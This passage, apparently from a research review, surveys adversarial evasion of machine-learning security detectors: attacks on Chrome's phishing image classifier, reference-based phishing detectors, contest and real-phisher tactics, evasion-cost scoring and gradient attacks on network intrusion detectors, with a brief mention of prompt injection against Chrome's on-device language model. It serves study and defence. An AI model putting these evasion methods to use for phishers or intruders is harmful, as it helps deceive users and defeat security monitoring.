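where S is the step size and Z is the whole number that represents zero. Suppose a layer has S = 0.4 and Z = 131 and calculates a value of 2.37. Dividing by 0.4 and adding 131 gives 136.9, which the network stores as 137, and 137 stands for 2.4. Such errors are small, but this network has 55 hidden layers. An attack prepared on a copy without the rounding might fail on the original.

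The compressed format made the model less convenient to attack but no more robust. The researchers rebuilt the network in a format that allows gradients to be calculated, and added steps between the layers to imitate the rounding. The original and rebuilt versions gave the same verdicts on ten phishing pages and ten ordinary ones.

### Changes that survive shrinking

The attack also had to change the network's input without making the page look wrong to a person. That input is only a shrunken screenshot, but the attacker can change only the full-size page, and many small changes would average out when Chrome shrinks the screenshot.

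Miao and colleagues first looked for a slightly altered 48-by-48 picture that the network would accept. They then looked for a full-size picture that shrinks to exactly that smaller picture and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original page. Searching for both at once would have involved far too many combinations.

Many full-size pictures shrink to the same small one, so the attacker can choose among them. Suppose shrinking averages each area of 900 pixels, and the average brightness of one area has to fall by 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker could darken 27 pixels by 100 each, which would leave a visible speck, or all 900 by 3, which hardly anyone would notice. The researchers required the change to be spread out. They also favoured changes to parts of the page that people rarely look at and set tighter limits on conspicuous areas, such as the login button.

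A norm, which measures the size of a change, makes more sense here than for malware because a person looks at the page. The researchers also used a separate model to predict where visitors would look, and found that the changes hardly affected its predictions. Participants in a user study had difficulty picking out the altered areas.

The last step was to build a page that looked like the altered picture and still accepted a victim's typing and clicks. Miao and colleagues left out sensitive details of their method to prevent misuse.

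### All 135 pages passed

The researchers collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier had caught, 50 from the reporting site PhishTank and 85 from a similar service, OpenPhish. After they altered the pages, the classifier no longer flagged any of them. Only 20 also needed changes to get past the logistic regression stage. Preparing the altered picture for each page took an average of 10.7 minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics card.

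The researchers ran the test in Chromium and hosted the pages on a local server so that the altered ones would not leak. Chromium normally skips local pages, so they had to switch off that exception. The result covers the two models in the browser but not the rest of Google's protection. More than half of the pages imitated Microsoft, so the sample is weaker evidence about other brands than its size suggests.

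If a phishing page gets past the browser's models, Chrome won't report it to Google, but others still can. In May 2020, Pourmohamad and colleagues set up 315 harmless imitations of phishing pages and reported them directly to Google. Within a week, Google's blocklist covered 310 of them on desktop Chrome. A page altered to evade the models might therefore last longer than an unaltered one, but probably not indefinitely.

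### Two quick defences

Miao and colleagues tried two lightweight defences. For adversarial training, they retrained the classifier on 50 of their altered pages, and it then detected all of the remaining 85. For noise filtering, they smoothed each screenshot before classification, which blurs away some of the small changes. The original classifier then detected 92 of the 135 altered pages, or 68.1%.

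These figures are encouraging but provide little evidence of how the defences would fare against a determined attacker. The researchers prepared all the altered pages against the undefended classifier. They did not attack the retrained classifier or include the smoothing in the search for new changes. They also used the same method to produce the training and test pages, so the retrained classifier, as with PDFrate, may still be open to other attacks. The paper gives no false positive rates for the defences.

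Miao and colleagues recommended that Google update the model regularly instead of keeping the same weights for a long time. They do not report any response from Google.

### How much the classifier caught without an attack

The classifier had already caught the 135 pages, so they do not show how many phishing pages it misses. Pourmohamad and colleagues, who followed Chrome's detector from 2019 to 2023, found that it missed most phishing pages. In May 2020, before the image classifier was in use, they visited 300 confirmed phishing pages. Chrome never classified 34% of them, sometimes because the model had not loaded or because extracting the features took longer than the half second allowed. Of those it did classify, it recognised only 14% as phishing.

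Results were better by April 2023, when Chrome had the image classifier. The researchers set up new imitation phishing pages and reported none of them, so that only the browser could alert Google:

| Type of page | Protection level | On Google's blocklist within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, visible to everyone | Standard | 34 of 70 |
| Login page, visible to everyone | Enhanced | 23 of 35 |
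| Login page, hidden from automated visitors | Standard | 1 of 35 |
| Login page, hidden from automated visitors | Enhanced | 3 of 35 |
| No login form at first, for example a QR code | Both | 0 of 70 |

In a comparable test in May 2020, the figure was one page out of 175. The image classifier may account for much of the improvement, but Google had also changed other parts of the system. The pages came from only three phishing kits, so the exact rates might differ for other designs.

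An attacker in 2023 therefore had simpler options than rebuilding a neural network. Pages that did not start with a login form avoided detection in all 70 cases, and this method needed no gradients. Miao and colleagues' attack matters most for pages that have to look like a famous login page from the start, and it would matter more if Google closed the simpler gaps.

### Detectors that match a page to a brand

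Some researchers have tried to exploit the attacker's need for a convincing imitation. Their *reference-based* detectors keep a list of well-known brands with their logos and web addresses. If a page shows PayPal's logo but its address does not belong to PayPal, the detector flags it. An attacker who changes the logo enough to avoid a match might also fail to convince the victim.

Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, tested two such systems, PhishIntention and its successor DynaPhish. Both work from a screenshot and combine three neural networks. An object detector finds logos, buttons and input fields. A logo matcher compares the logo's shape and text with those of 3,061 stored logos. A third network detects whether the page requests a password. DynaPhish can also search the web for unfamiliar brands and try logging in with made-up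 details, since a site that accepts any password is probably fake.

Earlier studies had reported that these networks resisted gradient attacks almost completely. They relied on a defence that replaces a common step inside the networks, max(0, x), with a staircase:

f(x) = max(0, α · ⌈x/α⌉)

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With α = 0.5, every input above 0.5 and up to 1 gives the same output, 1. The staircase is flat between its steps, so a gradient attack stalls. But an attacker who knows about the staircase can calculate slopes from the smooth version instead, because the two rise together. The missing gradients had therefore only hidden the weakness, as they had in Chrome's compressed model. Using the smooth version's slopes and better-chosen goals, Roh and colleagues fooled the three networks separately in 84.1% to 95.6% of cases with the defence still in place.

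They then attacked DynaPhish as a whole. The table gives its recall, the share of phishing pages that it caught.

| Attack | What the attacker has to know | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all objects from the object detector | The object detector | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Fool the logo matcher and the password-page network | Both of those networks | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Cover half of the logo with a white block | Nothing about the detector | 0.79 | 0.48 |

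The most effective attack needed to fool only the object detector. The other two networks depend on what it finds, so having three networks in a row added little protection. In one example, the password-page network still recognised a login page after the researchers had erased the picture and left only the outlines of the detected objects. The network relied on the arrangement of these outlines, so it had almost nothing to use when the detector found no objects. In a separate test of attacks on the logo matcher, the web search raised recall only from 0.12 to 0.16, partly because it sometimes stored the wrong logo. For one small bank, it found the logo of a large company that was running an event with the bank.

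The first two attacks assume white-box access to the networks they target. Roh and colleagues consider this reasonable partly because object detectors of this type are publicly available, but an attacker who has the same type of network may still lack the trained model. Covering the logo with a block requires no such access, but the effect depended heavily on the block's size and shape. DynaPhish missed an average of 29.2% of pages across all the blocks tried, compared with 20.8% without an attack.

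They also set looser limits on appearance than Miao and colleagues did. The altered logo had to look nearly the same as the original, but they accepted some visible changes elsewhere on the page, reasoning that such detectors usually run without a person watching. A victim might still notice those changes. The original phishing sites were no longer online, so the researchers worked from stored screenshots. They assumed that DynaPhish's login test would expose a fake site whenever the system reached that test, which favours the detector.

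Roh and colleagues' main countermeasure was again blurring. A light blur raised the detection of altered logos from 1.5% to 72.9%. It also reduced the share of altered screenshots in which the object detector found nothing from 95.6% to 0.3%, with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary pages. They had criticised earlier studies for not considering attackers who adapt to a defence, but they tested the blur only on alterations prepared without taking it into account. They had already adapted their own attacks to the resizing of screenshots, and an attacker might be able to adapt to blurring in the same way.

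Roh and colleagues also noticed that logos were harder to disguise when they had plain lettering, small symbols or none, and a single-colour background. They suggest that companies consider this when designing logos, though they did not redesign any to test the idea.

### Chrome's detection in 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2023 attack on a recent version of Chrome. The 135 altered pages are probably out of date, because Chrome downloads its models and thresholds separately from the browser and Google can replace them at any time. During their study, Pourmohamad and colleagues saw the threshold for the logistic regression model change from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.2 and back to 0.5. But as long as Chrome runs an image classifier on the user's computer, an attacker can extract the new model and repeat the search. This takes some engineering work and about ten minutes per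 page.

The main addition since then is a language model. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, announced that Chrome 137 would run Gemini Nano, a small Google model, on the user's computer. It was meant at first for pages that claim the computer has a virus and urge the user to call a fake support line. When a page shows certain warning signs, such as trying to take control of the keyboard, Chrome gives the page's contents to the model. The model extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose, and Google's servers combine these with other information to reach a verdict. Bawa and colleagues give the same reasons for running the model on the device as were given for the older classifiers, and add that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes.

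Chrome runs the language model sparingly to save computing power, and sends its signals to Google only for users who have chosen Enhanced Protection. Other users benefit indirectly when Google adds the sites it finds to the blocklist. Google's *Chrome 146 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) still describe Standard protection as the default. On-device scam detection has since reached Android, according to Google's release notes from early 2026. In its earlier announcement, Google also named parcel-tracking and unpaid-toll scams as future targets, but did not say that the language model would replace the image classifier for imitation login pages.

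In the older design, the servers never check a page that scores below the thresholds. In the newer one, as Bawa and colleagues describe it, the servers receive the language model's signals whenever a warning sign has triggered the check, and they can still reject a page that the model misjudged. An attacker would have to avoid the triggers or get past both the model and the servers' check, which does not run on users' computers.

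Chrome stores the language model itself on users' computers, so attackers can study it at leisure too. beSpacific's *Chrome’s AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026), quoting The Verge, reports that the model's weights are in a 4 GB file. That is over a thousand times the size of the image classifier that Miao and colleagues extracted. Users can find the file in the browser's folder, and Google has begun testing a switch to turn the model off, according to TechRadar's *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model*. Bawa and colleagues mentioned two possible exploits that Google was still working on with researchers: a "timing bypass" and *prompt injection*, in which a page contains text written to mislead the model that reads it.

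## What phishers and contest entrants did to get past detectors

Miao and colleagues showed that a gradient attack could get phishing pages past Chrome's image classifier, but not that any criminal had used one. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of such attacks in practice in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a joint paper by university researchers and security staff at companies such as Meta and Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Of the more than 1,600 reports it held in August 2022, a search for "evasion" returned two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then studied three cases using inside information from companies and contest organisers.

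### A month of doubtful pages

One security company's phishing detector combined several image classifiers for tasks such as matching logos and finding input forms. It blocked or allowed a page automatically when the score was clear, and sent doubtful pages to human analysts. Phishers could not see the scores. To learn even the verdict, they would have had to subscribe to the product, visit their own page and wait for its address to appear on a blocklist.

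The detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. Its results were uncertain for 9,174 of the pages that imitated the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these, looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages. The results for the other 4,500 were uncertain because ordinary changes to websites, such as a new company logo or Netflix's frequently changing background, had made the pages unlike anything in the training data.

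The researchers sorted the 100 candidates by tactic. Some pages used more than one, so the numbers add up to 147.

| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
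| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Cropping, blurring, stretching and masking interfere with software that reads text in pictures, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. None requires access to a model. However, they only made the detector uncertain, and an analyst still had to decide.

### Why finding no gradient attacks proves little

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that phishers use low-effort tactics and probably don't compute gradients to find them. That is a reasonable reading of these 100 pages, but the paper's title goes further than the evidence. They acknowledge this on their conference poster, which ends with "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!"

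The search would have missed the most successful gradient attacks. Attackers who have a model usually aim for a score well inside the harmless range, and the detector would have allowed such a page without showing it to an analyst. The researchers also picked their candidates by eye, so they could have missed changes designed to be hard to see, like those of Miao and colleagues. No one can tell from a finished page how its maker chose the changes. A phisher might blur a logo on a hunch, or because blurring changed a surrogate model's output. Even if the researchers could have recognised every page made with gradients, finding none among 100 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

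Incident databases are weaker evidence still, because they contain only attacks that somebody noticed, understood and reported. Yet *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, still cites the lack of recorded gradient attacks as one reason to consider them impractical. It also argues that real attackers have no access to the model. This is a better reason, but whether it holds depends on the product. Nasr and colleagues, for example, attacked Gmail with a model that Google had published.

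### A contest won with 320 queries

In August and September 2021, contestants in the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition received ten phishing pages and had 42 days to get them past seven detectors. They could change a page's code but not its appearance. The detectors returned an exact phishing probability, and a page earned a point for each detector that rated it below 0.1. The ranking depended on points and the number of queries. Four teams earned all 70 points.

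| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (two Kaspersky researchers) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third (one person) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Submitting all ten pages used 70 queries, because every detector scored every page. The winners made fewer queries in total than five full submissions would have used. They and the third-placed entrant needed so few because they knew a lot about how web pages work. The fourth-placed team apparently automated its search, which took 31 times as many queries as the winners needed but probably little human effort.

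The winning attack used 47% fewer queries than the one in third place, but it seems to have taken much more time. The third-placed entrant, working alone, finished on day 12. If both winners worked for the full 42 days, they spent 84 person-days, seven times as many (the paper says eight). The real difference may be much smaller, because nobody recorded working hours and the winners said they had waited to see how others did.

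The rules also influenced the methods. The winners had considered training surrogate models, which requires many queries, but said they dropped the idea when they saw on the public leaderboard that a rival had needed only a few hundred. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this account because the dates do not quite fit. They think the third-placed entrant's early result pushed later teams to use fewer queries, since from day 12 everyone knew they had to beat 608.

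A phisher might not prefer the winning method. Someone with a copy of Chrome's classifier can run it 10,000 times with very little effort, so automation might be the easiest choice. But the security company's detector showed phishers no scores, so they could not have made even 320 informative queries against it.

Expert knowledge also beat complicated methods in the same competition's 2020 malware contest. Quiring and colleagues won the defensive round with a detector that combined signatures, machine learning and a check for attackers who probe it repeatedly. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted in the attacking round. Ceschin and colleagues won the attacking round by hiding each of the 50 malicious programs inside another program. All 50 got past every detector, including the defensive winner.

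### Facebook's four layers

Spammers on Facebook get much less information than the contestants did. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the company's defences, as of 2022, as four layers that a spammer has to get through:

- *Automation*: is a script or bot performing the action?
- *Access*: did the user obtain the account and its permissions legitimately, or is the account fake or stolen?
- *Activity*: does the account act at a normal speed, and do its actions and contacts resemble those of ordinary users?
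- *Application*: does the content itself break the rules, for example by showing nudity?

The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack work mostly in the application layer. A query attack that submits thousands of slightly different pictures would normally fail at the automation layer, before the model classified many of them.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask the user to solve a puzzle, or wait and see, and identical posts can lead to different responses. If the response also depends on the account's history or comes after an unpredictable delay, the attacker learns little from comparing responses.

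The layers also rely on the fact that each spam post earns very little, so spammers have to post a lot, which makes them conspicuous. Someone who posts rarely and imitates ordinary users is harder to catch, but Facebook can tolerate missing a few such accounts because the method earns too little to become common. This reasoning would not apply to a patient attacker with a more valuable goal than selling fake sunglasses. The case study explains why query attacks should be difficult, but it gives no detection rates to show how often they fail.

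In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested query attacks on commercial image-recognition services and found that they succeeded less often than published rates of over 95% had suggested. They attribute the difference to common mistakes in earlier experiments.

Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, made a similar argument about scale in a Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if someone used them on a large scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the software that generated the files. He thought it took much more work to build a tool whose output had no recognisable pattern than to calculate an adversarial example. Battista Biggio, who had helped develop the gradient attack on PDF detectors, replied that he and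 his colleagues had wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others, and had never tried to bypass a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, because Berlin was talking about mass campaigns and most researchers imagine a few inconspicuous attacks.

### Changes to the page and changes inside the detector

A phisher normally controls the page and nothing else. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, compared this situation with one in which the attacker has also broken into the detector. They distinguish three places where a change can enter. Take a phishing page with an address 40 characters long:

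- In the *website space*, the phisher can only change the page or its address. To make the detector record a length of 20, the phisher needs an address with 20 characters.
- In the *preprocessing space*, an intruder interferes with the software that extracts the features, so that it records 20 for the 40-character address. The value still has to pass the detector's checks for impossible or inconsistent features.
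- In the *machine-learning space*, the intruder changes the features after those checks and can even enter a length of 0, which no real address has.

Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan use this distinction to defend older studies that changed only feature values. Pierazzi and colleagues had objected that there might be no real object with those values, but an intruder inside the detector doesn't need a real object. This defense is logically sound, but it assumes a much more capable attacker than an ordinary phisher. Anyone who has already taken over a victim's browser has little need for a fake login page. *SpacePhish* itself treats such attacks as resource-intensive and unlikely in phishing.

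The researchers tested 18 detectors, covering two datasets, three types of model and three sets of features (the address, the page's content, or both). They repeated the experiments 50 times with different random samples. In the attacks that took the least effort, the phisher knew some of the features, guessed at useful changes to the page and never saw the detector's response.

The results depended heavily on the model and the data. On one dataset, easy changes to both the address and the content reduced the detection rate of logistic regression from 86% to 36%. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other dataset, logistic regression again failed badly and the neural network did slightly worse, but the random forest showed no statistically significant change. Some attacks raised the detection rate. A random forest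 that used only addresses caught 56% of the phishing pages before one attack and about 84% afterwards.

Attacks inside the detector were usually stronger than attacks on the page itself. On one dataset, changing content features in the machine-learning space got every page past the detectors that used only content. The same detectors caught many more pages when the changes were made during preprocessing or on the page. In an extended version of the study, *Multi-SpacePhish* (2024), Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti combined changes to pages with changes to features, and in some cases detection fell from 95% to zero.

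Low-effort changes cause a loss of a few percentage points, which seems small by comparison. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan consider even a 1% difference important, because such changes take seconds to automate and criminals create thousands of phishing sites every day.

### Do people notice the changes?

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to deceive a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 470 people in the United States in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* Each participant saw screenshots of seven genuine pages from well-known brands and eight phishing pages imitating such brands, and rated how legitimate each page was. Half of the participants saw only ordinary phishing pages among the eight. For the other half, four were pages that the researchers had altered to fool their own detector, and four came from the security company's 100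 evasive pages.

| Phishing page | Share of answers that recognised it |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Background image added | 50% |
| Small images added at the bottom | 53% |
| Password visible while typing | 56% |
| Spelling mistakes added | 85% |
| Evasive pages made by real phishers | 63% |

Only the pages with spelling mistakes and those from real phishers were significantly easier to recognise than unaltered ones. A new background changes far more of the picture than a few wrong letters do, yet only three of the 89 comments that the researchers analysed for pages with a new background mentioned it. The number of altered pixels would therefore be a poor guide to what people notice.

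The participants recognised half of the phishing pages and 86% to 88% of the genuine ones, so they tended to trust what they saw rather than guess at random. They were slightly worse at judging pages from brands whose sites they visited often, which the researchers suspect was due to overconfidence.

Adding even obvious spelling mistakes to a page could be worthwhile for a phisher. The researchers' detector caught 98% of unaltered phishing pages. If 1,000 people each followed a link to a different phishing page, about 20 would see the page and about ten would be fooled. If spelling mistakes got every page past the detector, all 1,000 would see the page and about 150 would be fooled. In practice, the detector would still catch some of the altered pages.

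The real phishers' pages are harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues describe them as having bypassed the company's detector, but the earlier paper says only that the detector was unsure. The pages covered only eight of the 15 brands and came from different phishers than the unaltered pages, so people may have recognised them for reasons unrelated to evasion. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, which probably improved their results. However, they saw only screenshots without web addresses, so they lacked a possible clue.

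### Putting a price on evasion

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) scores each change to a website by how hard it is to make, much as Dalvi and colleagues did for spam in 2004. Query counts leave out human effort, and the number of altered features does not show how hard each one was to alter. The paper's phishing detectors describe a website by 30 features, each with the value −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate), and the attacker may only raise these values.

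| Kind of feature | Examples | One step up | From −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links, forms, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Intermediate | Length of domain registration, listing in Google | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, number of visitors | 4 | 8 |

One unit means a change that a phisher can make within a day, and four units mean one that takes several weeks. Most phishing campaigns end within three days, so a stricter version of the scale assumes that phishers cannot make any infrastructure feature fully legitimate.

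The *minimal evasion cost* of a phishing site x is the lowest total price at which the detector f accepts it:

MEC(x) = min C(x → x′), subject to f(x′) = legitimate

Here C is the total cost of the changes that turn x into x′. A search program tries combinations of changes in order of increasing cost, so the first one that evades the detector gives the exact minimum. Suppose a detector would accept a site if either its certificate or the age of its domain went from suspicious to legitimate. Changing the certificate costs 2 and changing the age costs 8, so the site's minimal evasion cost is at most 2, however much weight the detector gives to age.

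Allagan and colleagues tested four types of model on a public dataset of 11,055 websites and calculated the evasion cost for 300 phishing sites that all four had detected. The models' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median evasion cost was 2 for each. About 80% or more of the changes involved the same kind of low-cost surface feature, mainly where the page's links led, the state of its certificate and where its form sent data.

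A better model may not help, as a simple proof shows. If one change at the lowest price is enough for at least half of the detected sites to evade a model, the median minimal evasion cost can't be higher than that price. The defender has to remove the low-priced features or make them harder to change. The researchers tried a set of eight features that relied mostly on infrastructure but kept the certificate. Under the strict price list, 17% to 19% of the sites could no longer evade three of the models within the budget of 18 units. Every site could still evade logistic regression, and the median cost for sites that could evade the other models remained 2 units. The smaller feature set also reduced those models' accuracy from about 95% or 96% to 90%.

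With all 30 features, an attacker limited to 50 queries and a simpler search did almost as well as one with unlimited queries. At a budget of 2, the share of sites still detected was at most eight percentage points higher for the limited attacker.

The median of 2 depends partly on how many units the study assigned to changing each feature. When Allagan and colleagues doubled the units for surface features, the median doubled to 4, though the attacks still concentrated on the same three features. The units have no fixed value in money, and the 2015 dataset lacks modern evidence such as a page's visual similarity to a brand. The researchers also changed only feature values and built no actual pages. They underestimated attackers in one respect, since real attackers could also add harmless material.

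The prices also leave out the victims an attacker loses when a change makes the page less convincing. A spelling mistake costs almost nothing to insert, but in Yuan and colleagues' test it reduced the share of answers that mistook a phishing page for a genuine one, from 49% to 15%.

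## Network intrusion detection: high laboratory success, disputed practicality

Network intrusion detectors, like antivirus products, increasingly use machine learning as well as signatures. They send their alerts to the company's security staff, so unlike a phisher, who can check whether a page has appeared on a blocklist, an intruder usually can't see whether the detector has flagged them.

Gradient attacks greatly reduce the accuracy of network intrusion detectors in the laboratory. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases in which accuracy fell from 99% to 16%. Researchers disagree about whether a real intruder could achieve anything similar.

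### From packets to flow features

Computers send data in packets. A router or similar device forwards a record of the packets to the detector. Software there groups the packets exchanged between the same two programs into a *flow* and summarises each flow as a row of numbers, such as its duration, the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, the average packet size and the pauses between packets. Many detectors classify traffic from these numbers alone. CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public Canadian dataset from 2018, has about 80 of these numbers, called features, for each flow.

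Many of these numbers depend on one another. Suppose a malicious flow lasts two seconds and sends 5,000 bytes in ten packets. A gradient attack finds that the detector would accept the flow if it had 12 packets averaging 450 bytes.

| Feature | Original flow | Two features changed freely | Two 200-byte packets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Packets | 10 | 12 | 12 |
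| Average packet size (bytes) | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| Total bytes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,400 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,700 |

No traffic can match the middle column, because 12 packets of 450 bytes make 5,400 bytes, not 5,000. An intruder could reach both target values by sending two more packets of 200 bytes each, but this would also change the total and both rates. Those changes might make the detector more likely to flag the flow. They are side-effect features, like those that transplanted code brought into Android apps.

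Other features are outside the intruder's control. The receiving server determines how many packets it sends back and how quickly. Some features, such as the protocol number, can take only a few values.

### A typical gradient attack

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, carried out a typical laboratory attack as part of their case against its relevance. They trained three models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using 50 features, and attacked them with three standard gradient methods. The simplest, the *fast gradient sign method*, calculates:

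x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

x is the list of features, J measures the model's error and ∇J contains the slope of that error for each feature. The method uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves every feature up or down by the same amount ε on a common scale. It does not check whether the new packet count, average and total are still consistent with each other. The other two methods repeat this step with smaller changes.

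The table shows the results for one of the repeated methods, projected gradient descent. Before the attack, all three models detected practically every malicious flow.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Malicious flows detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 50.1% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 92.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 0% |

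The accuracy figures make evasion look more dangerous than it was, because elShehaby and Matrawy altered every flow in the test set, including the harmless ones. An intruder cannot normally alter other people's traffic. The convolutional network still caught 92% of the malicious flows, and its accuracy fell mainly because it flagged about three quarters of the harmless ones.

A real intruder would also need the trained model to calculate the slopes, and access to the detector's internals to overwrite the features. The experiment placed no limits on changes to features that only the server controls. elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately assumed such a strong attacker to test whether a simple defence would still help. These assumptions are common, however. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling realistic adversarial attacks against network intrusion detection systems*, objected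 that existing studies gave attackers complete knowledge of the detector or let them interact with it freely.

### The argument that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy first posted their paper in 2023 and revised it in March 2026. They set out what an attacker needs in an *attack tree*, a diagram that breaks a goal down into the conditions for reaching it. It has two main branches.

One approach is for the attacker to change the features directly. This requires access to the detector's internal data, which an outsider is very unlikely to have. elShehaby and Matrawy add that an attacker with enough control of the detector to submit traffic and read the verdicts could use trial and error instead of gradients.

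Alternatively, the attacker can change packets. The altered packets must still reach their destination, do their damage and produce the intended features. Computers discard packets with faulty headers, and changing the content of a packet that carries an attack on a database may make the attack fail. The attacker must also know which features the detector uses. Guessing from popular public datasets might work, but the detector may use other features. Alerts go only to security staff, so the attacker can't see the detector's decisions and learn from them.

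The last part of the argument is that networks change, so their owners may retrain detectors regularly, and an attack prepared against one version of a detector may fail against a later one. To test this, elShehaby and Matrawy retrained their models daily on a random sample of all the traffic collected so far, without adding adversarial examples. They then attacked each retrained model with slopes calculated from the original model.

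After one day, every model was back above 90% accuracy, and the support vector machine had returned to its pre-attack 99.8%. The fully connected network recovered less well. Under projected gradient descent, it detected 89.6% of malicious flows after one retraining and 86.1% after two, so the outdated attack still got about one malicious flow in seven past it.

The quick recovery is surprising, because transfer attacks often work between models trained on different data, as Biggio and colleagues found with PDFs, and yesterday's detector should be an especially good surrogate for today's. This may be because the attacks staged for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 differed in kind from day to day, so the models may have changed more overnight than they would in an ordinary network.

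The experiment covered only three days, and its attacker did not adapt to the retraining. An attacker who expected retraining could train several surrogate models on recent traffic and look for changes that fool all of them, as Nasr and colleagues did with Magika. Daily retraining also requires someone to label each day's traffic correctly, which the dataset's makers had already done for this experiment. elShehaby and Matrawy present retraining as an additional hurdle for attackers and acknowledge that an update can also make a model misclassify inputs it used to classify correctly.

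### Attacks without access to the model

*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, June 2025) proposes an attack for intruders who cannot see the detector's verdicts. The attacker makes small random changes to traffic and monitors the detector's response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delays for indirect signs that it is working harder. When these measures change abruptly, the attacker uses statistical tests to find out which traffic features were responsible. In the experiment, these were the flow's duration, its total number of packets, and its packets and bytes per second. The attacker then shifts those features further.

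The attack targeted a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and reduced its accuracy from 99.25% to 48%. The share of malicious traffic it detected fell from 97% to 44%. A second detector, which looked for unusual traffic, caught only 16% of the altered samples.

The attacker does not need the detector's verdicts, but the feedback this attack requires may be just as hard to get. A computer elsewhere on the network cannot normally read the detector's processor load or memory use. Response times are easier to observe, but elShehaby and Matrawy point out that they also depend on the hardware and on how busy the network is. They add that the attacker would need access to the network for a long time, which increases the risk of discovery.

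It is also doubtful whether the altered traffic could exist. Ennaji and colleagues kept each change small and left out strongly correlated features when looking for the sensitive ones. But the published algorithm shifts each chosen feature separately, by a set fraction of its usual variation. It changes packet count, duration and packets per second without recalculating the third from the first two. The paper describes sending the altered traffic back into the network, but reports no check that it still did harm.

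Another reason the accuracy figures are hard to compare is that the mix of traffic appears to have changed. Combined with the detection rates and the share of alerts that were correct, the figures imply that about one flow in eight was malicious before the attack and about one in two afterwards. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from this change, so the fall in detection from 97% to 44% is the more useful result.

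Islam Debicha took more care with validity in an attack that disguises the traffic of a botnet, a group of infected computers under an attacker's control. The attack changes only features the attacker controls directly, which are the duration of the communication and the number of packets and bytes the infected computers send. It then adjusts the remaining features to be consistent with those changes. Debicha prepared the attack on surrogate models, and it needs no queries. He concluded that fooling such detectors under black-box conditions is entirely possible. However, elShehaby and Matrawy note that the attacker in this study had half of the target's training data, which nobody could obtain just by listening to traffic from a few infected machines.

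### A smaller model, and changes made blindly

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), elShehaby and Matrawy argue that expensive protection against gradient attacks may waste money if those attacks are unrealistic. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 features. Deeper networks were easier to fool on average, and so were most networks with more features. The best compromise was a network with a single hidden layer and 30 features. It took about eight seconds to train and classified unaltered traffic almost perfectly.

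The researchers then compared this small network with adversarially trained four- and five-layer networks that used every feature. At the largest budget they tested, gradient attacks fooled the small network less than 30% of the time, comparable deep networks more than half the time, and deep networks with other internal functions almost always.

This comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is useless, because the researchers did not apply it to the small network. They attribute part of the small network's robustness to *gradient masking*. Its internal function, max(0, x), is flat for negative inputs. This may hide the network's weakness without removing it, as the staircase did in the phishing detectors that Roh and colleagues attacked. An attack prepared on a surrogate with smoother functions might do better here too, but the study did not test one.

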